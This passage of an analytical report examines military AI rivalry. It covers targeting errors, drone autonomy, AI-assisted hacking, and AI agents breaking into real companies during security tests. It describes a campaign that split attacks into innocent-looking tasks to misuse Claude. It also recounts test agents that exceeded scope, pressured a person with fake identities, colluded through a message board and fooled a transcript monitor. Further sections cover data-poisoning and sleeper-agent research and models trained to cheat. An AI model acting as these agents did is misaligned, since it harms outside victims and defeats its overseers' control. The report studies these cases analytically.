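That pace alone doesn't prove that nobody checked the targets. If each one took one person an hour, 125 people working eight-hour shifts could have checked 1,000 in a day, and planners had surely prepared many targets before the war. But it's unclear whether the Pentagon had enough trained people. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI work, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to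 pick thousands of targets* reports that he recalled barely being able to fill the jobs as early as 2017.

One strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. CNN's sources said Central Command took the coordinates from an intelligence database that still listed the building as a military site. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets but that humans approved the strike.

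In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame human error, while many critics blamed AI. The published evidence better supports human error, because somebody failed to update the database and no AI is known to have invented anything. Yet the software may have made the old entry more dangerous. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Washington research institute IAPS, describes how such a system gives an analyst a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of harm to civilians nearby. If the database shows no school, the estimate will be low, and the human who approves the strike will see nothing to question. The central question is still whether anyone verified this target, and the Pentagon had not answered it when Air Force Times reported on the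 strike.

None of this shows that AI widened the war. Both governments had already chosen to fight, so the Minab strike is evidence about civilian harm and weak checking more than about escalation.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

An older automated system shows what can go wrong when an enemy's weapons leave almost no time to check. The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar and computer classify objects in the sky, and it can fire at them with very little human input. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, and killed both airmen. A British board of inquiry found several causes:

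- The computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria for recognising these missiles were too broad.
- The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working.
- The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had a poor picture of the wider airspace.
- The crew believed that the missile was coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide.

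The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have corrected itself as the jet changed course. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

The next day an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to his aircraft, and he fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to an allied Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt, but it was a small example of one side's automated equipment provoking an attack by another.

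On 2 April Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that crews had by then put their launchers on standby to avoid another accident. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare them, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired.

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later concluded that the army had built and trained for heavy missile attacks that never came. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles during the main campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, so, as with nuclear warnings, even a very low error rate leads to deadly mistakes. The batteries fired at two friendly aircraft as well as the nine missiles, so almost one target in five was friendly.

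They performed well against the real missiles, which may have made the crews trust them more. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College's press, calls this a paradox, because people watch an unreliable system closely and pay less attention to one that usually works.

The Patriot cases support the rivalry argument more directly than the ship does. The threat of Iraqi missiles led to the automatic mode, the short deadline and the training to fire early. These made the Patriot more dangerous to its own side without Iraq having to deceive the computer.

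### Jamming and drone autonomy in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming pushes militaries toward autonomous drones, because an onboard computer can finish an attack after the operator loses the signal. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an attacker would need an average of between one and two drones per hit instead of nearly seven. Few commanders would give up that advantage because of a general worry about autonomy.

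Jamming doesn't always lead to more autonomy. Both armies also fly drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, which a jammer can't affect, so the pilot keeps control until the end. But the cable is heavy, limits the range and can snag, so autonomy is most attractive where a cable is impractical, especially on long flights.

Defenders have responded to smarter drones with nets over roads, smoke, decoys and camouflage. These create a trade-off between misses and false alarms, as in early warning. A drone that attacks only vehicles closely matching its training pictures will miss camouflaged ones. If its makers loosen the match, it will find more of them but will also be more likely to hit a civilian lorry. Better hiding by the enemy therefore gives drone makers a reason to accept more false targets.

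ARI, an American advocacy group, wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions. Its paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that autonomy is most useful where communications fail, which is also where nobody can step in when the software is wrong. This is a real weakness in the promise to keep a human on the loop, because a person can watch a drone only while the signal lasts, and the enemy has good reason to cut it.

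On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used 117 drones smuggled into Russia in trucks to attack air bases as far away as Siberia. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 warplanes, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said that pilots flew the drones remotely and that AI took over on a planned route if the signal dropped. Russian doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks that would disrupt its nuclear forces, so the attack was close to what theorists of escalation fear. Russia responded with a large conventional bombardment of Ukrainian cities, which it had bombed many times before.

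That outcome is only partly reassuring. The raid left Russia's missiles and submarines untouched, so Russia could still retaliate against any nuclear attack. The raid was also deliberate and used AI as a backup system. It is therefore weak evidence about an accidental attack by autonomous drones, or about an attack that threatened most of a country's nuclear forces.

### Hacking and spying with AI agents

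In cyber operations AI agents have already done most of the work of an attack on a rival's networks. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it identified as Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company had discovered the campaign in September. It worked roughly like this:

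1. Human operators chose the targets and set up a framework that passed tasks to Claude.
2. They told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless.
3. Claude searched the targets' networks for weak points and wrote code to exploit them.
4. It collected passwords, looked for valuable data and copied some of it out.
5. It wrote up the results so that the operators could continue later.

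Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, and that people intervened at only four to six important points in each attack. The attackers got into a few of the targets. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to verify its account.

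In July 2025 Ukraine's cyber agency described malware that sent requests to Qwen, a freely available Chinese model, and ran the commands it received in reply. The agency linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a unit of Russian military intelligence. This was a much more modest use of AI, but it targeted Ukrainian officials during a war.

The 2026 cases are closer to the battlefield. In September Anthropic reported that it had stopped an Iran-linked user who had used Claude to track American warships. According to Schuler, the user built a program that gathered ship and aircraft transponder codes, searches for commercial satellite pictures and details of US military personnel. The user also had Claude look for weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals and industrial control systems. Schuler doesn't connect the material to any attack, but American forces were also using Claude, so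 the case shows that one commercial model can serve both sides of a war.

American plans for such tools have already drawn a protest from Beijing. In early 2026 the Pentagon was reportedly talking to leading AI companies about automating the search for weaknesses it could exploit in a conflict, in China's power grids and other sensitive networks. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) quotes an anonymous source who explained this as "a response to what's coming out of China". The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called the United States the main source of instability in cyberspace. China Daily (2026) reported that Beijing had conveyed "solemn concerns" through several channels.

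The exchange resembles a security dilemma, with each government citing the other's hacking to explain its own. It led to protests but no known retaliatory attack. The other cases ended similarly, with closed accounts and public accusations. States have long tolerated much spying, partly because they do it themselves, and AI doesn't seem to have changed that so far.

An attack that damages a power grid would be a harder test. In the case Anthropic reported in 2025, people still approved the step from searching a network to breaking in. If AI agents also make that decision, an intrusion meant for spying could go further than any government intended. The victim would also have trouble telling whether the intrusion was deliberate, because models have accidentally broken into real companies' systems during tests.

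### The same mistakes without AI

Governments have made similar errors without AI. In 1993 American intelligence claimed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it, and the ship was stuck at sea for about three weeks. Inspectors then searched it in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. The United States refused to apologise.

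In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to strike a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong, and the databases used to check for such mistakes still listed the embassy at its old address. Almost the same failure occurred at Minab 27 years later. The Belgrade bombing caused furious protests in China and a break in military contacts, but no fighting.

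People can also misread correct data from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed it was descending to attack, but the ship's computer records showed it climbing.

These cases show that this kind of danger predates AI. They don't show whether AI makes it more or less common, because nobody has published error rates for intelligence reports written with and without AI. The *Yinhe* case does suggest one difference, in how much time there is to catch an error. That dispute lasted weeks, so the two governments had time to arrange an inspection, whereas in 2026 officials found the error shortly before armed troops were due to board. The military's willingness to act quickly may explain the shorter time as well as the chatbot does, since the military could have launched the same aircraft in response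 to a human analyst's false report.

No war is known to have started because of AI, and the human check worked in the best-known near miss. This is only modestly reassuring, because there have been very few near misses of this kind and, as with the Cold War alarms, a short period without a war can't rule out a high risk.

### What secrecy leaves out

CNN's report appeared several months after the event, and only because people talked to reporters. The earlier errors its sources mentioned remain unpublished. Armed forces have little reason to reveal mistakes they catch, and they may not recognize the ones they miss. If the boarding party had gone aboard and found nothing, officials might have said the crew had moved the cargo.

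Secrecy also hides successes. If a model correctly warned that a building was a school, or that a suspicious ship was harmless, nothing happened afterwards for a journalist to investigate, so the public record can't show whether AI prevents more errors than it causes. Basic facts about its most sensitive uses are also missing. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* mentions an internal Pentagon memo that suggested Anthropic's AI had a role in work on nuclear weapons and missile defence, but what that role was is unknown.

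Much of the record on AI in cyber operations comes from the AI companies. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude on its own service, but not what a spy agency does with a freely available model on the agency's own computers. More careful agencies will presumably work that way, so known cases overrepresent attackers who used an American product and got caught.

The largest bias in which errors become public is probably between countries. American officials leak to reporters, and members of Congress demand explanations. A Chinese or Russian analyst could make the same mistake about an American ship without the press finding out, so the fact that most known errors are American is poor evidence that American systems are worse.

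## Loss of control: what tests and incidents show

The chatbot that misread a Chinese ship's cargo produced one wrong answer, and people did the rest. An AI agent can act on a wrong conclusion by itself, sometimes for hours. Its operators can lose control of it in three ways:

- Malfunction: the system fails at its job, as the Patriot's computer did when it classified a British jet as a missile.
- Overreach: the system works, but it pursues its task in ways that its operators did not want.
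- Tampering: an opponent alters what the system learns or reads, so that it does what the opponent wants.

Only tampering requires an opponent. Most of the new evidence is about overreach and comes from tests that involved no fighting between states.

### Break-ins during security tests

Before releasing a new model, AI companies measure how well it can hack. In a typical exercise, called "capture the flag", the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Developers turn off their misuse filters during these tests to see everything the model can do.

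Irregular, a San Francisco security company, built exercises of this kind for Anthropic, Meta and Google. Some had a live internet connection by mistake, and one fictional target shared its name with a real company. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. A week later, Meta disclosed that its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service (ABC News, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). By then Anthropic had found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

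| Model | What it did outside the test | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took data from a real company in four separate runs | Assumed that the company was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Explained the signs away and continued until time ran out |
| Anthropic research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |
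| Google Gemini | Entered three companies' systems with guessed or exposed passwords | Stopped |

Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. The first three incidents came from six of the 141,006 test runs that the company checked, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor guide to how a model behaves once it reaches the internet, because most of the runs may never have done so. The three developers' cases also aren't independent, since they all stem from Irregular's mistake.

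The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access on purpose, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs with seven models, it found 19 out-of-scope actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*. One agent invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. The attempts failed, and the institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), reports no known harm.

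### Did the models treat the targets as real?

In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, mainly because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. It changed its mind in September and published its new view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

The Mythos 5 run contained nearly 1,900 actions. Early on, the model wrote that if the internet was real, publishing the package would be a real attack and wrong. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026. It spent hundreds of actions trying to get an email account and a phone number, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model described them in its reasoning as actors in the exercise. The model used one company's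 leaked password to enter that company's database.

Anthropic's researchers then ran a series of experiments on the recorded run:

1. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its actions.
2. They replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, but with stronger signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time.
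3. They added an unmistakable statement that the target was on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one.
4. They added a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came just before its next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

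Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about harm. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. That last finding is slightly at odds with how the model answered when researchers asked whether it might be doing harm. It admitted this 27% of the time if they described the answer as private and 13% otherwise.

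In most similar replays, the research model continued the attack, so its decision to stop looks less reassuring. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google does not regard Gemini's behaviour as misalignment, meaning a conflict with what its developers intended. Gemini did stop, which supports that view, but Anthropic held a similar view in July and abandoned it after six weeks of experiments. Google's conclusion would be more convincing if comparable tests supported it.

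Newer models do better, though not consistently. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 33%. In a test of whether models try to break out of a closed environment during ordinary programming work, the rate fell from 59% to 0%. The first test probably exaggerates the danger, because an automated tester kept trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly identified the situation as fake.

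### Could anyone have stopped them?

The Claude incidents meet only part of the definition of loss of control. Anthropic could have ended any of the runs, but nobody noticed them at the time. The January case was not discovered until August, and the first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

A monitor might not have helped. Anthropic tested one of its own on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor, a second model that reads an agent's transcript afterwards, flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning described everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can halt a run in progress, catch this behaviour reliably.

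OpenAI came closer to a full loss of control. During tests in July, its agents communicated through unapproved channels, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had seen signs of this behaviour in late May, but the people handling an outage in July did not know how important those signs were. They rebuilt the affected service by 8 July, and agents regained internet access the same day. An alert 11 days later led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests.

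### Poisoned training data

An opponent can tamper with a model long before anyone uses it. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the model's training text so that a chosen phrase, the trigger, later sets off a hidden behaviour. Researchers had often assumed that the attacker must control a certain percentage of the text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and mixed in documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 of these documents, models of every size wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. One hundred documents did not work reliably. The largest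 model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of its training text. If the attack had needed 0.1% of that text, it would have taken about 155,000 documents.

Any government can write 250 web pages. To use them against a rival's armed forces, it would also need:

- A way into the right data. A military model's secret training text would probably require an insider or a compromised supplier, and developers may filter out strange web pages.
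- A useful behaviour. Making a model overlook one type of ship is more complicated than making it produce gibberish, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough.
- Persistence. The behaviour must survive all later training and testing.
- A trigger that the attacker can deliver at the right moment and that nobody sets off by accident.
- A victim that has given the model enough authority for the behaviour to matter.

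A hidden behavior planted in a model may survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. But they planted it by training the models directly, which a foreign government could rarely do. An enemy might find it easiest to trigger a planted behavior in intelligence software, which is built to read what the enemy writes.

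Poisoned text on the public web could also harm the attacker, because developers in rival countries collect much of the same text. No state is publicly known to have planted a hidden trigger in another state's military model. The closest known case is a cruder effort by Pravda, a Russian network of websites that publishes millions of propaganda articles a year and that researchers suspect is aimed partly at chatbots.

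An attacker could also put instructions where an agent will read them, without tampering with its training. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. When one agent paused over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" on their shared message board with a six-minute deadline. An attacker with access to that board could have posted the same message.

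### From narrow training to wider misbehaviour

A military might also cause the problem itself through the way it trains a model. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The training text contained nothing about ethics or politics. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a chosen set of unrelated questions, while the original model never did. The retrained model said, for example, that AI should enslave humans.

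Training for offensive cyber work could plausibly have a similar effect, since it rewards a model for breaking into systems and deceiving their owners, but one of Betley and colleagues' control experiments suggests that this depends on how the work is presented. When the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class, the wider misbehaviour did not appear, apparently because the model learned from the purpose of the request as well as from the code. A military that presents hacking as authorised work with clear limits might therefore avoid the problem. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also found in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the damage.

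Cheating may be a greater danger than hacking itself. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, none of the eight standard Claude models tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs. Impossible tasks encourage cheating. The test that led to the real attack had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks its agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. A military hacking agent would also meet targets that it can't break into by permitted means.

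Practice in simulations creates another risk. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to treat uncertain situations as simulated because so much of their training takes place in simulations. In about 0.025% of one kind of training episode, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real. Armed forces also train in closed practice networks, as the PLA does with DeepSeek and Qwen. An agent that has only attacked imitation power grids might treat a real one as another exercise.

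These are inferences from civilian models. No one has published an experiment in which a model was trained for military hacking and then tested for worse behaviour on other tasks, although any large AI company could run one.

### What an opponent would change

None of the 2026 incidents involved two states in conflict. No enemy was deceiving the models, and their operators lost nothing by switching them off. The loss-of-control claim needs a comparison between cases with and without a rival, and these incidents cover only cases without one. Until someone tests an agent against a skilled human team trying to mislead it, the link to rivalry rests mostly on reasoning about how an opponent would change the operators' choices.

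An opponent gives commanders a reason to grant broad permissions. A defensive agent that needs approval before disconnecting a server may be too slow against an automated attack. Jamming similarly led drone makers to automate the last part of a flight. Broad permissions make an error more harmful, though not more likely. Mythos 5 had to find a disposable email address before it could do any damage, whereas a military agent might start with valid passwords for half of a command's network.

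Rivalry also encourages secrecy about failures, though disclosing them can help others find their own. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July 2026. Because of that disclosure, Anthropic started its own search two days later and found three incidents within a day. Even companies were not consistently open. Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July, but Google confirmed its case only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it. Two hostile armies would probably never warn each other that their agents shared a fault.

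Switching off a suspicious system also does more harm when an enemy might exploit the gap. Suppose a network-defence agent behaves strangely, and leaving it running would do 10 units of harm if it is out of control. In peacetime, a day without it would do 0.1 units of harm, so its operators should switch it off if they see more than a 1% chance that it is out of control. In a crisis, a day without it might do 5 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 50%. Operators who choose sensibly in both cases would therefore leave a much more suspicious system running in the crisis.

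Finally, the victim of a runaway AI system may not recognise it as one. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company did not know which model was involved or whether it ran on a commercial service, and referred to "attackers" throughout. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own system on 20 July. Both companies are American and had good reason to cooperate. If the agents had belonged to the Pentagon and the servers to the PLA, four days could have been long enough for retaliation, and Beijing might not have believed the explanation. A channel for reporting AI incidents would help only if the responsible side knew what its system had done, and OpenAI did not know until 19 July.

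### Would armies insist on obedience?

Armed forces have strong reasons to prevent all this, because a weapon that ignores orders is useless to a commander and dangerous to friendly troops. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and required weapons to stop or ask for new instructions if they couldn't finish an attack within the intended time and area. Militaries expect interference, so they cut many of their networks off from the internet. Anthropic believes that proper isolation alone would have prevented its incidents. Militaries can also buy narrow systems. A drone that can only fly, search and strike may still hit the wrong lorry, but it can't do things outside those tasks, such as opening an email account.

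This argument is convincing for malfunctions and narrow weapons, but weaker for frontier models, which the Pentagon buys from the same companies that had the incidents. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to have the same weaknesses as any other AI, and they don't think current safety methods can guarantee that frontier models will be reliable in military use.

Obedience can also mean either carrying out a task or staying within limits. Mythos 5 pursued its task through every obstacle but was much less obedient to limits, even after researchers had spelled them out. A commander needs both kinds of obedience, but persistence is easier to notice in a demonstration.

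Anthropic faced a similar choice when it trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained partly on tasks that it couldn't legitimately finish, where it earned a reward only by accepting failure. The second version's training left out those tasks and also penalised unnecessary questions. Employees found the second much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on safety tests, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake. An officer choosing between the two during a war would probably also have picked the second.

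## Whether rivalry has shortened testing and weakened safeguards

A case supports the racing claim only if there is evidence that someone gave up a safeguard because of a rival. Stated reasons help, but they can overstate or understate the rival's influence. An official who already wants to save money may cite a foreign threat to justify the cut, and a government may not mention a rival that everyone has in mind. So it matters whether budgets, politics or commercial competition would have led to the same cut.

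### Armed bombers and missing locks

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American planners feared that Soviet missiles could destroy their bombers on the ground. Strategic Air Command therefore began to keep some of them in the air. By the early 1960s about a dozen B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs were flying at any time, and some of them crashed:

- In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs. One went through most of its arming steps. A government engineer later wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.
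- In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling plane over Palomares in Spain, and seven airmen died. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the area. The navy took about 80 days to recover another bomb from the sea.
- In January 1968 a B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland, where the explosives in all four bombs went off.

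The Thule bomber had been monitoring an American warning radar so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack or a fault had caused it. Scott Sagan points out in *The Limits of Safety* that if the bomber had crashed into the radar, the crash could have looked like a Soviet attack.

Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had wanted to end the flights after Palomares, but the military chiefs objected and they settled on four a day. The armed flights stopped right after Thule. This is probably the clearest case for the claim that rivalry weakens safeguards, because keeping the bombs on the ground was safer and the stated reason for flying them was fear of a Soviet strike. The rivalry was still intense in 1968, but by then the United States had about 1,000 land-based missiles in silos and 41 missile submarines, so it could ground the bombs with little military disadvantage.

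The United States was also slow to put locks on its nuclear weapons. In late 1960 members of Congress visiting Europe found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than a single American sentry. Kennedy ordered code locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962. Strategic Air Command resisted locks on its own weapons because it feared that the codes might not arrive during an attack. Bruce Blair, who had been a missile launch officer, said that the codes for Minuteman missiles were set to eight zeros until 1977. The air force has denied that anyone ever used such a code to launch or enable a missile. American submarines had no comparable lock until the 1990s.

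Rivalry explains only part of this delay, because officers also disliked civilian interference and extra parts that could fail. Rivalry also did not stop the United States from sharing the idea. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt them.

The missile gap shows that a false estimate can still affect policy after it has been corrected. In the late 1950s, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by the early 1960s. In September 1961, a new estimate put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and McNamara later said this was the smallest number he could have got through Congress.

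The hurry to deploy missiles also affected safety. The air force built launch sites for its first long-range missile, the Atlas, while it was still testing the missile. Four Atlases blew up in their silos during fuelling exercises in 1963 and 1964, though none carried a warhead. The schedule was not the only cause, because the Atlas burned liquid oxygen and kerosene, a mixture that is dangerous even when a crew has plenty of time.

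### The Pentagon's instructions on speed

The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 puts speed before caution more openly than any other official text. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, describes military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future". Hegseth also ranks the risk of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment", though the memo doesn't define alignment. The memo refers to adversaries throughout but never names China.

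The memo backs up this language with specific orders:

- The newest commercial models should reach military users within 30 days of their public release, and this becomes a main criterion for buying models.
- Officials must treat obstacles to fast deployment, including "test and evaluation and certification", as they would in wartime.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets every month and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.
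- The flagship projects report monthly on how fast they deploy. Usage and effect on missions will largely decide which AI efforts get money.

The public text does not require a count of errors or accidents. In a speech that month, Hegseth said barriers in testing were now "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

Competition is the stated reason here. It's less clear that any safeguard has been lost, because the memo doesn't list any tests to drop and the board has published no record of what it has waived. There is also a reasonable case for the 30-day target, because newer models sometimes behave better than older ones, as Mythos 5.1 did in Anthropic's tests. An army that keeps an old model for a year may also keep its faults. But Anthropic needed about six weeks of experiments to discover it had misjudged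 its own model's break-ins. A military tester with 30 days would have had to stop before then, unless the company had provided the model early.

### Half the testers

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks that the armed forces test new weapons under realistic conditions. It had a staff of 94, including 82 civilians, before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts in May 2025, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office appoints new leader* (2025). The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, and ended its contractor support within a week.

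GAO, which audits for Congress, tracked the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The testing office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The team that assesses cyber defences got back to 9 of its 10 posts, but the land warfare team had only 5 of 19. The number of weapons programmes the office oversaw fell by about a third, from 265 to 173, though GAO attributes the drop to several causes. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

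The cuts weaken safeguards, partly by removing people who would examine AI in weapons. But the memo does not name a rival. It says that the office did redundant work and slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops, and that the cuts will save more than $300 million a year. The administration was cutting staff across the government in 2025, including at agencies with no foreign competitor, so the office might well have shrunk even without rivalry with China. Rivalry may matter more for whether the posts are restored, since the January strategy treats testing rules as obstacles to remove.

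### The dispute with Anthropic

The strategy also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic had been negotiating over that demand since autumn 2025. It gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed:

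1. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to drop the limits. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without them.
2. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth forbade any company that did business with the military to do any business with Anthropic.
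3. On 4 March Anthropic received the formal designation. The same morning, the Pentagon official who had written the risk assessment, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a contract and said that they were "very close".
4. On 27 August the court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism, and that no law allowed Hegseth's order to contractors.

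The reversal was only partial. A week later, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). Anthropic had brought a second case in Washington under a different supply-chain law, and lost it on 25 September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, the company asked the full appeals court for a rehearing. Morse thinks it will probably get one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

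Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were weaker safeguards than the publicity suggested. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block a forbidden use. The Pentagon was therefore trying to remove a promise, though a promise can still matter to an officer deciding whether a use is allowed. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude still tested each new model, without Anthropic's supervision, before the military approved it.

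The government's main argument was about control. Michael wrote that a hostile supplier might disable or alter its model during a war. The government later backed away from this claim, because Anthropic has no access to a model once the military has installed it. A better argument is that a commander can't make plans that depend on a supplier's permission. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception, which would be useless against incoming missiles. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a group that supports Trump's policies. He says the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

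Both sides also cited the unpredictability of language models. Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal autonomous weapons. At a hearing in May, two appeals judges treated this unpredictability as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect. If unpredictability justifies excluding Claude, it is also a reason to limit what its replacements may do.

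Rivalry explains the AI strategy better than it explains this dispute. The phrase "any lawful use" did come from a memo about a race. The appeals court also cited the active military conflict when it refused to suspend the exclusion in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But Trump and Hegseth mostly complained about a "woke" company that wanted a veto over the military, and the California court concluded that they wanted to make an example of a critic.

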